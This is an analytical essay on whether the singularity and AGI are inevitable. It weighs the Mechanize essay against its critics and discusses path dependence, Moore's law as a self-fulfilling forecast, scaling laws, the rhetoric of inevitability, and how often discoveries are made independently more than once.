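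In a companion essay on his blog The Technium, *Chosen, Inevitable, and Contingent*, Kelly separates two senses of "inevitable". In the weak sense, someone will eventually build almost anything that can be built, at least once. In the strong sense, people will adopt it so widely that no passing preference can divert it. AT&T showed a working picture phone in 1964 and put it on sale, but it had only about 500 subscribers at its peak, and the company gave up after ten years. Forty-five years after the demonstration, Kelly was making video calls from his computer, and he still saw a case both for and against calling the picture phone inevitable.

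He dismisses the weak sense as trivial, but it may be the one that matters for the singularity, because in Good's argument a single machine is enough to bring it about. Technologies usually meet the weak sense easily, since some "mad tinkerer" can be relied on to try. But if only a very large company can afford to build a superintelligence, the project will need heavy backing before anyone has seen it work.

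### The Mechanize essay, premise by premise

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, make the boldest recent case for the trend view. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that AI able to replace human workers entirely is inevitable, and that people can choose only whether to hasten it or wait for others to build it. Full automation is not quite the singularity, but it would include the job of designing AI, so it would also bring about Good's machines that design machines.

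They start with physical constraints. Every invention depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, so they argue that people discover this "tech tree" rather than design it, and that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. By their estimate, enough compute to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones but denies that this fixes their order. Drago points out that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields. The two sides can both be right about this, since many different inventions are possible at any one time. The GPT-4 example shows how soon one company used the compute, but not how long everyone else would have taken.

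Barnett and colleagues then compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who arrived in 1519. After more than 10,000 years of separation, both peoples had irrigation, street grids around public plazas, the concept of zero, money, monarchs, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution. Drago objects that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals, but Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. He also cites Roman concrete, which builders forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years, and the many societies that never developed a state.

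The wheel is a good counterexample to the idea that societies with the same problem always adopt the same tool. It is weaker evidence about societies under competition, because the Aztecs had no neighbours with carts. A determinist could reply that the Aztecs would have adopted carts eventually, but Drago rightly objects that no evidence could count against this claim unless it has a time limit.

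The argument depends most on its economic premise. Barnett and colleagues accept that people can restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well for nearly the same price. The United States could turn away from nuclear power because it had coal, oil and gas, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. Catholic monarchies failed to contain the printing press, Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery at home, and the American government failed to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. People have held back from human cloning, but only for about one generation, and cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage. Barnett and colleagues conclude that people can delay a technology that promises a quick and overwhelming advantage, but cannot forgo it.

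Drago objects that a claim about all technology has become a claim about only decisive technologies, and that the founders judge which were decisive by looking at what people built. That reasoning risks being circular, but one could avoid this by estimating a technology's advantage in advance. AI would probably still count as decisive, since governments and investors already expect enormous gains from it.

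Drago gives examples of people steering technology. Governments subsidised renewable energy until it could compete with fossil fuels, and the Apollo programme produced technologies that he thinks might otherwise have taken decades. He counts AI as another case, because donors funded OpenAI without expecting a return and Google published the design behind modern language models when keeping it secret would have been more profitable. These examples show that people can make a technology arrive sooner, which is compatible with the economic premise that people can't keep one from ever arriving.

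Barnett and colleagues compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. Barriers may delay the water, but it still reaches the valley floor. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, points out that much water sits in lakes and glaciers, some of it frozen for more than a million years. The Amish, too, have kept to their way of life despite modern incentives to change it. So a group can resist its incentives for a long time. But the rest of the country uses the technology that the Amish refuse, and their refusal would not stop a singularity that began elsewhere.

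The reply's comparison with the British Empire works better. Its author thinks the colonies were bound to become independent because Britain was too small to keep governing them. But America broke away quickly, Canada and Australia did so slowly, and Indian independence displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead, and the effects of these differences are still visible. Full automation might be just as certain and still turn out very differently depending on how people reach it. The author adds that people who speed it up can't excuse themselves by saying it is inevitable, because a faster transition leaves society less time to prepare.

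The last premise, which concerns only AI, is that AI that replaces workers will eventually beat AI that helps them. A vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues think the same holds for virtually every job. Drago thinks helpful tools could compete for a long time, because they have more potential customers and their makers can improve them faster. He also cited the poor quality of AI agents in 2025, but that part of his case is now much weaker, because as of late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

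He also argues that very few people can advance the frontier of AI, citing Meta's billion-dollar offer to one researcher. If enough of these people chose to build tools, tools might become the main form of AI. If he is right, a small group has real power over the form AI takes, although the group will matter less as AI systems do more of the research.

The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs speeding up a change it calls inevitable. Drago compares this to Calvin, who taught predestination but still preached to win converts. The founders are consistent, though, because they never denied that people can affect when the change happens.

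### Power laws and people without understudies

Two colleagues argued on LessWrong about whether the essay underrates individuals. One suggested that if history follows a power law, where a few people or events account for most of the total effect, a handful of decisions could send it in very different directions. The other replied in *Human agency at stake* that influence is indeed unequal but that technology converges anyway. People build each technology for a purpose, such as preserving writing, and over time they settle on whatever serves that purpose best. On this view automation is inevitable, but how fast, where and for whose benefit people introduce it is still open and depends largely on who owns the machines.

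A power law describes how unevenly people share influence, but not whether others could replace the most influential people. Kelly suggests how someone can be both outstanding and replaceable. If discovery is a lottery, he writes, great scientists are the people who buy lots of tickets. Others may hold tickets for the same prizes, and so could make the same discoveries.

Some individual decisions, however, are irreversible. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. A rival inventor might make a missed discovery a few years later, but nobody could have corrected a mistake by Petrov. *Human agency at stake* itself makes an exception to inevitability for a cataclysm that destroys humanity or returns it to the Stone Age. That is a large exception, because one person can sometimes cause or prevent such a cataclysm. A few people who never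 work on AI could therefore decide whether the singularity happens.

### How far path dependence goes

The image of the stream assumes there is only one valley. In *King Kong and Cold Fusion* (2001), the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, describes the same issue in terms of equilibria. According to Mokyr, accidents only divert an economy temporarily if it has a single stable path, but if it has several, a small accident can permanently determine which one it follows. Economists call it path dependence when early choices or accidents determine which technologies people build later.

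In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Matt Clancy uses a wide range of research on innovation to consider how technology might develop if history restarted soon after *Homo sapiens* evolved. He thinks path dependence is probably quite strong, because inventors make new technologies partly by combining old ones, and they explore the enormous number of possible combinations rather haphazardly. An idea that gets an early lead, often by luck, tends to keep it. But only a small share of the combinations may be useful, and researchers can reach the same laws of nature by many routes. Human inventors can also look ahead, unlike biological evolution. Clancy concludes that people can do a lot to change the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major kinds will probably appear eventually.

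Mokyr sees more room for accident because he starts one step earlier, with the knowledge of nature that a technique requires. When several people invent the same thing at once, this shows that the invention was likely given what they all knew. It does not show that they were likely to know it. If T is a technique and K the knowledge behind it, then

P(T) = P(T|K) × P(K) + P(T|not K) × P(not K),

where P(T|K) is the probability of the technique given the knowledge. T can be almost certain once K exists and still be unlikely overall, if K was unlikely and T is nearly impossible without it.

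Mokyr's examples include the telegraph. In 1819 Hans Oersted found that an electric current moves a compass needle, and the electromagnetic telegraph followed almost as a matter of course. Without that discovery, inventors might have perfected a telegraph that used the chemical effects of electricity. Without batteries, they might have kept improving the French semaphore, which could pass a signal from Paris to Toulon in 12 minutes. Chinese scholars had studied magnetism closely for centuries but seem never to have connected it with electricity. He concludes that if the West had never existed, humanity would probably never have seen a digital computer.

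This conflicts with Kelly's evidence less than it seems to, because the 53 innovations he compares are prehistoric and needed no science, whereas the computer depends on a body of science that, according to Mokyr, only the West produced. Kelly concedes that the course of civilisation is harder to make out than that of human growth, because we have seen only one example of civilisation.

Mokyr also calculates how quickly uncertainty builds up. If each of ten steps has a 95 percent chance of success once the one before it has succeeded, the chance of completing all ten is about 60 percent. That figure applies to one route over a fixed period. People may take a missed step later or reach the same result another way, so the calculation is a better guide to when something will arrive than to whether it will.

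How contingent AI looks depends on the point from which we imagine replaying history. Mokyr thinks the rise of Western technology was improbable as of 1400 but not as of 1800. If the knowledge stayed the same and only the techniques were replayed, he would expect the details to differ but not the essentials. People all over the world already know how to build computers and train neural networks, so a replay starting today favours the view that the singularity is a trend nobody directs.

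However, having the necessary knowledge does not guarantee that people will develop a technology. Chemists first made ether in 1540, but no surgeon operated with it until 1842, even though patients suffered terribly without it and the technique needed no scientific breakthrough. Mokyr thinks it could have come a century earlier. Superintelligence is unlikely to be delayed by a lack of interest, since many people have already thought of it and some are spending heavily to build it. It could still be delayed if it proves too difficult or the money stops.

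### Arrival, date and form

Physical constraints determine what people can build and rule out some sequences of invention, but people may never build something that is possible. The similarity between Aztec and Spanish society is evidence only about the broad form societies take. Of Mechanize's premises, the economic one bears most directly on whether a technology arrives at all, because it explains why people might build something they would rather not build. Even the argument that robots will outcompete assisted workers depends on this premise, since better machines make no difference unless those who do without them lose out to rivals.

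The conclusion that people can delay full automation but not prevent it also sets no limit on the delay. It could last five years, or three centuries, which was roughly the time between ether's discovery and its use as an anesthetic. For everyone now alive, a delay of three centuries would have the same effect as prevention. As in Dafoe's account of competition, the pressure to build the first superintelligence depends on what people expect it to do.

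## How forecasts help to produce the trends they describe

Expectations have helped to set the pace of improvement in computer chips. If chips kept to Moore's law partly because their makers were working to its schedule, the trend depended in part on what people decided to do. Yet people cite Moore's law more often than any other trend as proof that progress happens by itself, and Fisher and Severini note that both Vinge and Kurzweil used it as a template for technology in general.

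### Two forecasts, ten years apart

Gordon Moore was head of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker, when he wrote *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), the article behind Moore's law. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so adding components made each one cheaper. Beyond some point, though, crowded chips came out faulty so often that the savings disappeared. Moore put the number that made each component cheapest at about 10 in 1962 and 50 in 1965. He judged that this number was roughly doubling every year and saw no reason for that to change for at least ten years, which meant 65,000 components by 1975. He thought manufacturers already had the basic technology and wrote that "Only the engineering effort is needed," so he was assuming that people would make that effort.

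Ten years later Moore was at Intel, which he had co-founded. In his talk *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), he lowered the predicted rate to a doubling every two years, starting around the end of the decade. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies the number of components by 32 instead of 1,024. The popular figure of 18 months comes from neither forecast.

### How the forecast became a target

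The historian Christophe Lécuyer argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) that Moore designed the law as a tool. At Fairchild and then at Intel, he used it to drive improvements in products and manufacturing, sell chips and outcompete other firms. To keep pace with the law, Intel needed other companies to develop the materials and equipment for ever smaller components, so Moore and his closest associates promoted it throughout the industry.

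Intel's way of working increased this dependence. Another historian, Cyrus Mody, explains in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor, and that Intel left long-range research to companies such as IBM and RCA. Other chip makers followed Intel's example. The research they all needed ended up spread among equipment makers, universities and government programmes, none of which could see everything the others were doing. Changing one step of chipmaking also forces changes to the steps before and after it, and firms have to plan each change long before the chip that needs it exists. A shared target let them all prepare for the same kind of chip in the same year.

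In November 1992, the American chip industry wrote down its targets at a three-day workshop in Texas, with Moore as general chair (Spencer and Seidel, 2004, *International Technology Roadmaps*). About 200 people from industry, universities and government split into eleven working groups, on subjects such as packaging and lithography (the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon). They set out what the industry would need for each generation of chips up to 2007. Memory chips would quadruple in capacity every three years, from 16 million bits to 16 billion, and the smallest features would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1 micrometres. The groups also divided up the cost of processing a silicon wafer, allotting 35 percent to lithography.

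The people involved knew that other speeds were possible. At a workshop in 1991, industry and government considered reaching one generation of chips earlier than forecast. Spencer and Seidel report that people in the industry generally felt it could go faster, but that there were doubts about whether the extra speed was worth the money. When the organisers updated the roadmap in 1994, many experts thought that quadrupling every three years for another 15 years was too much to assume. But there was no agreed slower rate, so the committee kept the old one.

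Even chief executives of chip companies may not have felt they were choosing to follow Moore's law. According to Mody, they were largely locked into it because they believed their collaborators and competitors were locked in too. Moore made the same observation in 1996. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation, quotes his remark that such a forecast, once established, "becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knows it will fall behind if it departs from the predicted trend.

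### Eighteen times as many researchers

Staying on the curve became steadily harder. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split growth into two parts:

growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

A doubling every two years is a steady growth rate of about 35 percent a year, as the American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020) points out. Bloom and colleagues found that by the time they wrote, achieving this rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. With the workforce of the early 1970s and the productivity of recent years, transistor density would grow by about 2 percent a year and take some 36 years to double. Growth would have slowed less than this if the industry had never hired more people, because a smaller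 workforce would have used up the easy ideas more slowly. Still, the steady growth depended on companies and governments paying for more and more research.

Kevin Kelly could read the same figures the other way. According to Mody, Kelly holds that Moore's law is inherent in the materials, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. On this view, the rate may have stayed the same despite 18 times the effort because effort makes no difference. The figures alone cannot rule this out, since effort and difficulty rose together. Kelly's view would have more support if companies had cut research for a long period and density had kept doubling anyway. Without such evidence, it seems far more likely that the extra researchers were useful, given what they cost.

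### Did the industry really follow the law?

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi argues that the law was not accurate and did not drive the industry. He shows that its meaning kept changing. In 1965 Moore counted components on the cheapest kind of chip, but by 1975 he was counting them on the most complex chips. Later writers applied the law to the power of processors, and then to the computing power that a fixed sum buys. When Moore redrew the curve in 1979, most of the Intel chips on his chart fell below it by a factor of ten, a hundred or even a thousand.

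Moore judged his own forecast generously. He had predicted a chip with about 64,000 components for 1975, and his newest example was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. Tuomi found that Moore had plotted this chip at roughly 32,000 components and then calculated as if it had 64,000. Intel did not introduce a 64-kilobit memory until 1979.

The memory chip was a charge-coupled device, a type that Moore expected to keep the yearly doubling going for several more years. Natural background radiation turned out to corrupt its contents, and the industry's belief in the curve was not enough to make the chip work. Intel dropped the product after a few months, and the slowdown that Moore had predicted for about 1980 came almost at once.

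Tuomi credits the rapid progress to unusual economic conditions. For decades, progress depended mainly on the supply of new technology, and demand was hardly a constraint. The microprocessor also let manufacturers sell one design in huge numbers, while software writers did most of the work of adapting it and bore the cost.

He is right that a law with so many versions is easy to confirm, and nobody should credit it with an exact doubling time. But a loose fit is weak evidence that a target had no influence. A company that aims to double density in two years and takes three may still have gone faster than it would have without the target. The timing is a better reason to doubt that influence, because chips had been improving quickly for about three decades before the 1992 workshop. The roadmaps therefore cannot have started the trend, though they may have kept it going when each step needed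 more researchers and more cooperation between firms. Lécuyer's account covers earlier years, but it is mainly about what Moore did at two companies and how he promoted the law, and it doesn't settle how much difference the promotion made.

### A model of a self-fulfilling forecast

A simple formula shows why this kind of dispute is so hard to settle. It adapts one that Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, uses for the probability of an event:

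arrival date = a × forecast date + (1 − a) × date without the forecast

The number a lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far a forecast moves an event towards the predicted date. Suppose experts predict that a machine will arrive in 2030, but without the forecast it would arrive in 2040. If a is 0, nobody acts on the forecast and the machine arrives in 2040. If a is 0.5, it arrives in 2035, and if a is 0.9, it arrives in 2031. A pessimistic forecast can also delay the machine. If a is 0.5, a forecast of 2050 would delay it until 2045.

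The experts predicted 2030, but without their forecast the machine would have arrived in 2040. If a is 0.9, it arrives in 2031, and they look like excellent forecasters. An observer cannot tell whether the forecast moved the arrival forward from 2040 or the machine would have arrived in 2031 anyway. Moore's law presents the same problem, because the chart would fit the forecast well under either explanation. Separating the two explanations requires an estimate of what would have happened without the forecast, which nobody can observe directly.

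The formula also implies that, as long as a is less than 1, the only forecast that can come exactly true is the date on which the machine would have arrived anyway. People who want to hasten its arrival by forecasting must therefore announce a date earlier than the one they expect. If a equals 1, the forecast is really a plan, because the machine will arrive on whatever date is announced.

Forecasters may have reasons to try to influence the events they predict. Chan proves that the usual ways of rewarding accuracy stop encouraging honesty when a forecast affects the event. For example, an event might have a 70 percent chance of happening, and a forecast might move that chance a quarter of the way towards the announced number. Under a common scoring rule that penalises the square of the error, and if nobody checks for misreporting, the forecaster does best by announcing 80 percent. This raises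 the true chance to 72.5 percent and improves the forecaster's expected score, because the event is now slightly more predictable. A forecaster who also stands to profit from the event has a further reason to exaggerate.

In practice, a is not constant and can be negative. Chan gives the example of an election forecast so confident that the favourite's supporters stay at home. Goertzel complained that Kurzweil's date of 2029 encouraged investors to wait. A frightening forecast of AI in 2030 might lead to laws that slow it down. If a were −0.2, the machine in the example would arrive in 2042, two years later than if the experts had made no forecast.

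### Scaling laws and the dates for AGI

Scaling laws, the nearest thing to Moore's law in AI, are regularities in how much better a model becomes at prediction as its developers make it larger and train it on more data. According to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), these laws are central to the strategies of the companies pursuing AGI. Researchers use them to estimate how much improvement more compute will bring, and the companies use the estimates to guide research and investment.

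A scaling law differs from Moore's law in that it contains no dates. In simplified form, the error of a model falls with compute like this:

error = constant × compute^(−κ)

The exponent κ (kappa) measures how quickly error falls as compute increases. If κ were 0.05, ten times the compute would reduce the error by about 11 percent, and a further 11 percent reduction would take another tenfold increase. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) concludes that scaling can continue only if engineers keep doubling the efficiency of hardware, algorithms and systems. There is no agreed pace for those doublings, let alone one as definite as Moore's law.

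A scaling law predicts how much a model will improve with more compute, and people decide how much compute to buy and when. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe developers as betting that compute will stay important, and they cite hundreds of billions of dollars of announced data centres. They think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

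This process is only partly self-fulfilling. Investors who believe that more compute improves models will pay for it, and if they are right, models improve sooner. But their belief does not determine κ. If models had stopped improving with more compute, confident investors would have lost more money, just as Intel's confidence did not make its charge-coupled memory succeed.

Sarma and colleagues, whose review was drafted mainly by AI models under human direction, similarly think that optimistic forecasts of AGI attract money and talented people, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it by discouraging investment. This makes some of their own evidence harder to interpret. They rate three signals as highly robust: the growth of compute, the amount of investment, and the movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. They think this movement is stronger evidence because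 it appears across independent forecasting methods. But the three signals are not separate pieces of evidence if early dates attract investment, the investment buys compute, and forecasters who extrapolate from compute then move their dates earlier. Sarma and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives and may therefore make the same mistakes.

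They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how the expected date would change if investment followed a different path. In terms of the formula, this is an attempt to estimate the date without the forecast. Such an estimate would be more useful to a government than another overall probability.

No single date for AGI has nearly the standing that the chip roadmaps had. The large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, while some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. People can't coordinate on a schedule when the dates are so far apart, but they can still race. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a transformative AGI creates pressure to build it first, whatever the date. They want to add a "competition explosion" to the mechanisms that theorists of the singularity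 usually discuss.

Forecasts of endless acceleration fulfil themselves only if people act on them. Fisher and Severini recall the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling of coal output. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but no industry organised itself to make that happen.

### What speeches and essays can reveal about causes

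Several studies of texts argue that talk of inevitability hides decisions made by particular companies. *The Compulsory Imaginary*, by Emilio Barkett, compares Altman's 2024 essay with one published soon afterwards by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic. Altman sums up the technical history as "deep learning worked". Barkett wrongly calls this a passive construction, but it does leave out the people who chose that line of research over its rivals and those who paid for it. Neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or what the companies owe their investors. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) examines a sentence of Altman's in which humanity spends thousands of years learning to "melt sand" and ends up with AI. It argues that this kind of history justifies immense investment and can make critics look like opponents of progress.

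Barkett's case is weaker for Amodei. In the passage the study quotes from, Amodei writes that humanity was already heading toward democracy and the rule of law, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and presents AI as a way to get there sooner. Someone could believe this and still think companies might decide not to build AGI.

The effect of such talk may be easier to see in the Senate hearings, because the senators responded. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* quotes William Dally of the chip designer Nvidia, who told senators that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle" because the algorithms are public and anyone can send software around the world at the press of a button. Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. The study argues that belief in inevitability makes legislators' work easier, since they need not consider whether to slow AI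 down. Dally's argument is fair for software, but Nvidia's chips have to be physically shipped.

Even here, the evidence of influence is weak. The genie is a cliché that Booker could have picked up anywhere. Blumenthal may have doubted that a pause would happen because he knew how his colleagues would vote. Investment could also influence forecasts, since a company that has already committed its money has good reason to describe the result as certain.

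Studies like these can establish what people said, in what order, and what they left out. They can show that an executive described a company's choice as a stage of history, but not whether investors or senators believed it, or what those people would have done if they had heard something else. Barkett claims only to explain how the essays work, not how readers received them, and allows that imitation or shared market pressure may partly explain why the two essays resemble each other. The texts give us the forecast in the formula but not the value of a. To estimate a, researchers would need other evidence, such as records of why a board approved a data centre, or an experiment in which some officials read that AGI is inevitable and others read that it is a choice.

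### One trend, thousands of people

Moore's law is strong evidence that technology does not advance by itself. Mody quotes the historian David Brock, who wrote that it "has not and will not happen of its own accord", and the 18-fold growth in the number of researchers supports this. But this gives little support to the project view, which requires the people who decide to be identifiable and hard to replace. Thousands of people in hundreds of organisations kept the trend going, and an executive who chose to slow down would probably have lost customers to a firm that did not.

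Moore comes closest to being an individual driver of the trend. Yet Tuomi notes that many people in the field already knew in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling regularly, so someone else could have drawn the graph. Moore was harder to replace as a promoter, because he led a major company and could bring its suppliers and rivals together. But his influence depended on their finding the target useful.

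Thousands of people can keep a trend going without any of them being able to stop it alone. If each firm works to the pace it expects of the others, a firm that slows down alone only harms itself, but a credible agreement on a slower pace could change what all of them do. The American semiconductor industry might have reached such an agreement through its 1994 roadmap committee, although buyers would have rewarded any firm that broke it. Whether a few people could agree to slow AI depends on how many organisations can afford the next large increase in compute, and on whether those organisations trust one another to hold back.

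## How often someone else would have made the discovery

A small group can't decide whether the singularity happens if other people would soon have done the same work. Nobody can rerun history without the group, so researchers study multiple discovery, in which two or more people or teams independently make the same discovery or invention. Each case shows that someone else would have made the discovery without the first discoverer. Kevin Kelly relied on such cases when he argued that technology follows a set path, but they support that argument only if they are common. Estimates of how common they are range from about one in five thousand to more than half.

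### Why a list gives no rate

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 discoveries and inventions that people had made independently more than once. According to Allport's 1924 review, *Social Change*, Ogburn explained that a culture gives its inventors a stock of materials and concepts from which inventions inevitably follow.

The sociologist Robert Merton collected about 260 cases of multiple discovery in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", so a discovery with only one discoverer is the exception that needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries were still unknown when he died and were made again independently by other scientists. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* makes a similar claim about technology,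 citing surveys of hundreds of significant inventions in which almost all had two or more independent inventors at nearly the same time. The few exceptions often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment, which makes sense because other inventors were not likely to have the same accident.

These lists can't show how often discovery is multiple, because their compilers looked for multiple discoveries and didn't count the rest. Merton's cases would make up nearly all discoveries if scientists had made 300 in the period he covered, but fewer than one in a thousand if they had made 300,000. Longer lists have the same problem, and so do lists of significant inventions, because significant inventions may attract unusually many inventors.

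Merton's supporters can correctly reply that the lack of a second discoverer proves little, because once someone announces a discovery, everyone else who might have made it reads about it and turns to something else. This makes replaceability hard to measure. But if every discovery with a single discoverer counts as one that others would have made too, no evidence could count against Merton's hypothesis.

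### Counting scientists who came second

To measure how often scientists independently make the same discovery, researchers need a set of projects chosen without knowing whether they had rivals. The sociologist Warren Hagstrom came close with a 1966 survey of American scientists. He reported in *Competition in Science* (1974) that more than 60 percent had lost at least one discovery to someone who published first. But that figure covers a whole career. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy prefers another of Hagstrom's questions, which Hagstrom put to 1,947 academics. Of those who answered, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. The two results are consistent if a scientist carries out about forty projects in a career, since 1 − 0.975^40 is about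 64 percent.

Surveys depend on memory and on what people regard as the same discovery. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided both problems by studying structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication. The data bank keeps it confidential, usually for two to six months, so Hill and Stein could identify teams that had finished the same or a very similar protein before either saw the other's result. Between 1999 and 2017, about 5 percent of 67,297 projects were in such a race, and 2.9 percent of all projects lost one. The rate was 8 percent in a smaller sample of races that involved a top journal and an early loss. Biologists asked about a similar situation guessed 27 percent.

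The 2.9 percent is an undercount because it includes only losing teams that had already finished. Where the records were good enough, Hill and Stein found 1,778 teams that had collected their data but lost before finishing, and 979 that lost afterwards. Including the earlier losers would nearly triple the rate, but would still leave out anyone who gave up before collecting data.

Clancy also reviews several attempts to find twins without asking the scientists. Painter and colleagues searched articles on evolutionary medicine for new technical words that later authors kept using. Of 3,488 such words, 197 (5.6 percent) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year, though some of those papers had the same author. Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors habitually cite together, and found 10,927 pairs in a database of 29.3 million papers, or about one pair for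 every 2,700 papers. His method can only find papers that are cited often enough, by papers whose full text is available, so the pairs are much more useful for studying what twins have in common than for estimating how many there are.

The lowest figure comes from patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to whoever invented something first, even if someone else filed first, so the patent office held a proceeding called an interference when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 interferences between 1998 and 2014, while inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications over roughly the same years. Even if every interference involved two people who had independently invented the same thing, such cases equal only about 0.02 percent of successful applications. But an interference required both inventors to apply for a patent and the office to notice the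 overlap. An inventor who gave up after hearing about a rival would not appear in the records.

Clancy therefore also measures how often the patent office rejects an application because an earlier patent already covers the idea. This gives a rate of at most about 8 percent per decade. He puts little weight on it, since some of those applicants may have copied the earlier invention and others may have first applied for too broad a patent.

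### Twenty years without a second discoverer

Replaceability depends on how long the world would have waited for someone else, and a count of near-ties doesn't answer that directly. Clancy makes a rough conversion. If p is the chance each year that someone else publishes an idea, and this chance stays constant, then

chance that nobody has published it after t years = (1 − p)^t.

With p at 2 percent a year, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is 0.98^20, or about 67 percent. At 3 percent it is 0.97^20, or about 54 percent. So if the original discoverer drops an ordinary idea, it will more likely than not still be unpublished two decades later. If the 2 to 3 percent risk covers a two-year project instead of a single year, the chance is 74 to 82 percent. If p is 10 percent a year, the chance is only 12 percent. The average wait is 1/p years, or 40 years at 2.5 percent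 and 10 years at 10 percent.

These results depend heavily on the time period the measured rate covers. Clancy treats 2 to 3 percent as a yearly chance, and the protein figure is one of his reasons for that range. But the 2.9 percent of teams that lost a race lost it during the few months between uploading a structure and releasing it. If that period lasts six months, 20 years contain 40 of them, and the chance that nobody else has solved the protein by the end is 0.971^40, or 31 percent. If it lasts two months, the chance is 3 percent. These calculations probably overstate the chance of rediscovery, because rival teams often start at about the same time and so finish together, and the risk may not stay that high for two decades. Still, they make "less than even odds" of rediscovery a weak conclusion, at least for proteins.

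When some ideas are more likely to be rediscovered than others, fewer are rediscovered over time than the average rate suggests. Suppose one idea in ten has a 25 percent chance of rediscovery each year and the other nine have none. The average is 2.5 percent a year, but after 20 years other people have found nearly all of the first group and none of the rest, so about 90 percent of the ideas are still missing. If every idea had a 2.5 percent chance each year, about 60 percent would be missing. We therefore can't infer much about a particular discovery from an average rate unless we also know how many other people were trying to make it.

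### Potter's inventions

Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025) looks only at inventions that turned out to matter. Potter, who writes about the history of technology and industry, took about 190 inventions from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, all dating from between 1800 and 1970, and searched the history of each for independent rivals. He counted three kinds of evidence:

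- a description of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked
- a serious attempt to build the invention
- a success or near-success.

He found at least one of these for 105 of the inventions, or 55 percent. For 72 of them, or 38 percent, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. The shares varied little between mechanical, chemical, electrical and other inventions, and the overall share did not clearly change over the 170 years.

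The larger number includes some people who might never have produced a working invention. Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea for a transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Labs applied for its patent, but he almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials of the time. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and metal catalysts, as Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch later did, and failed. The 72 cases are therefore better evidence of whether someone else would have produced a working invention. Potter also left out rivals who seemed merely to copy, such as Thomas Hancock, who developed his process for vulcanising rubber after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. In many other cases he had to rely on historians' judgement that two inventors had worked independently.

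Potter's rates look far higher than Clancy's partly because the two use different units. Clancy's 2 to 3 percent is a chance per year, while Potter counted rivals who worked decades apart. Over 20 years, a yearly chance of 2 to 3 percent compounds to 33 to 46 percent, a range that includes Potter's 38 percent.

That can't be the whole explanation, because many of the rivals succeeded at almost the same time. Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle both ran their first jet engines in 1937, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. At 2 or 3 percent a year, near-ties like these would be rare. Potter and Clancy agree that they probably happen because problems known to be important attract many people, who then draw on the same materials and techniques. Everyone who ran a coal mine knew that lamps caused fires, so many inventors worked on a safety lamp.

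The protein data support this. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses what biologists could have known before starting a project to predict how many citations each structure would receive. Structures near the top of this ranking were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom, an increase of 60 percent. Clancy adds that the most popular group of related proteins in their data received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. But a rise of 4 percentage points is much too small to account for Potter's figures. Even a promising protein is one of thousands, whereas the telephone and the electric light were among the most sought-after inventions of their time.

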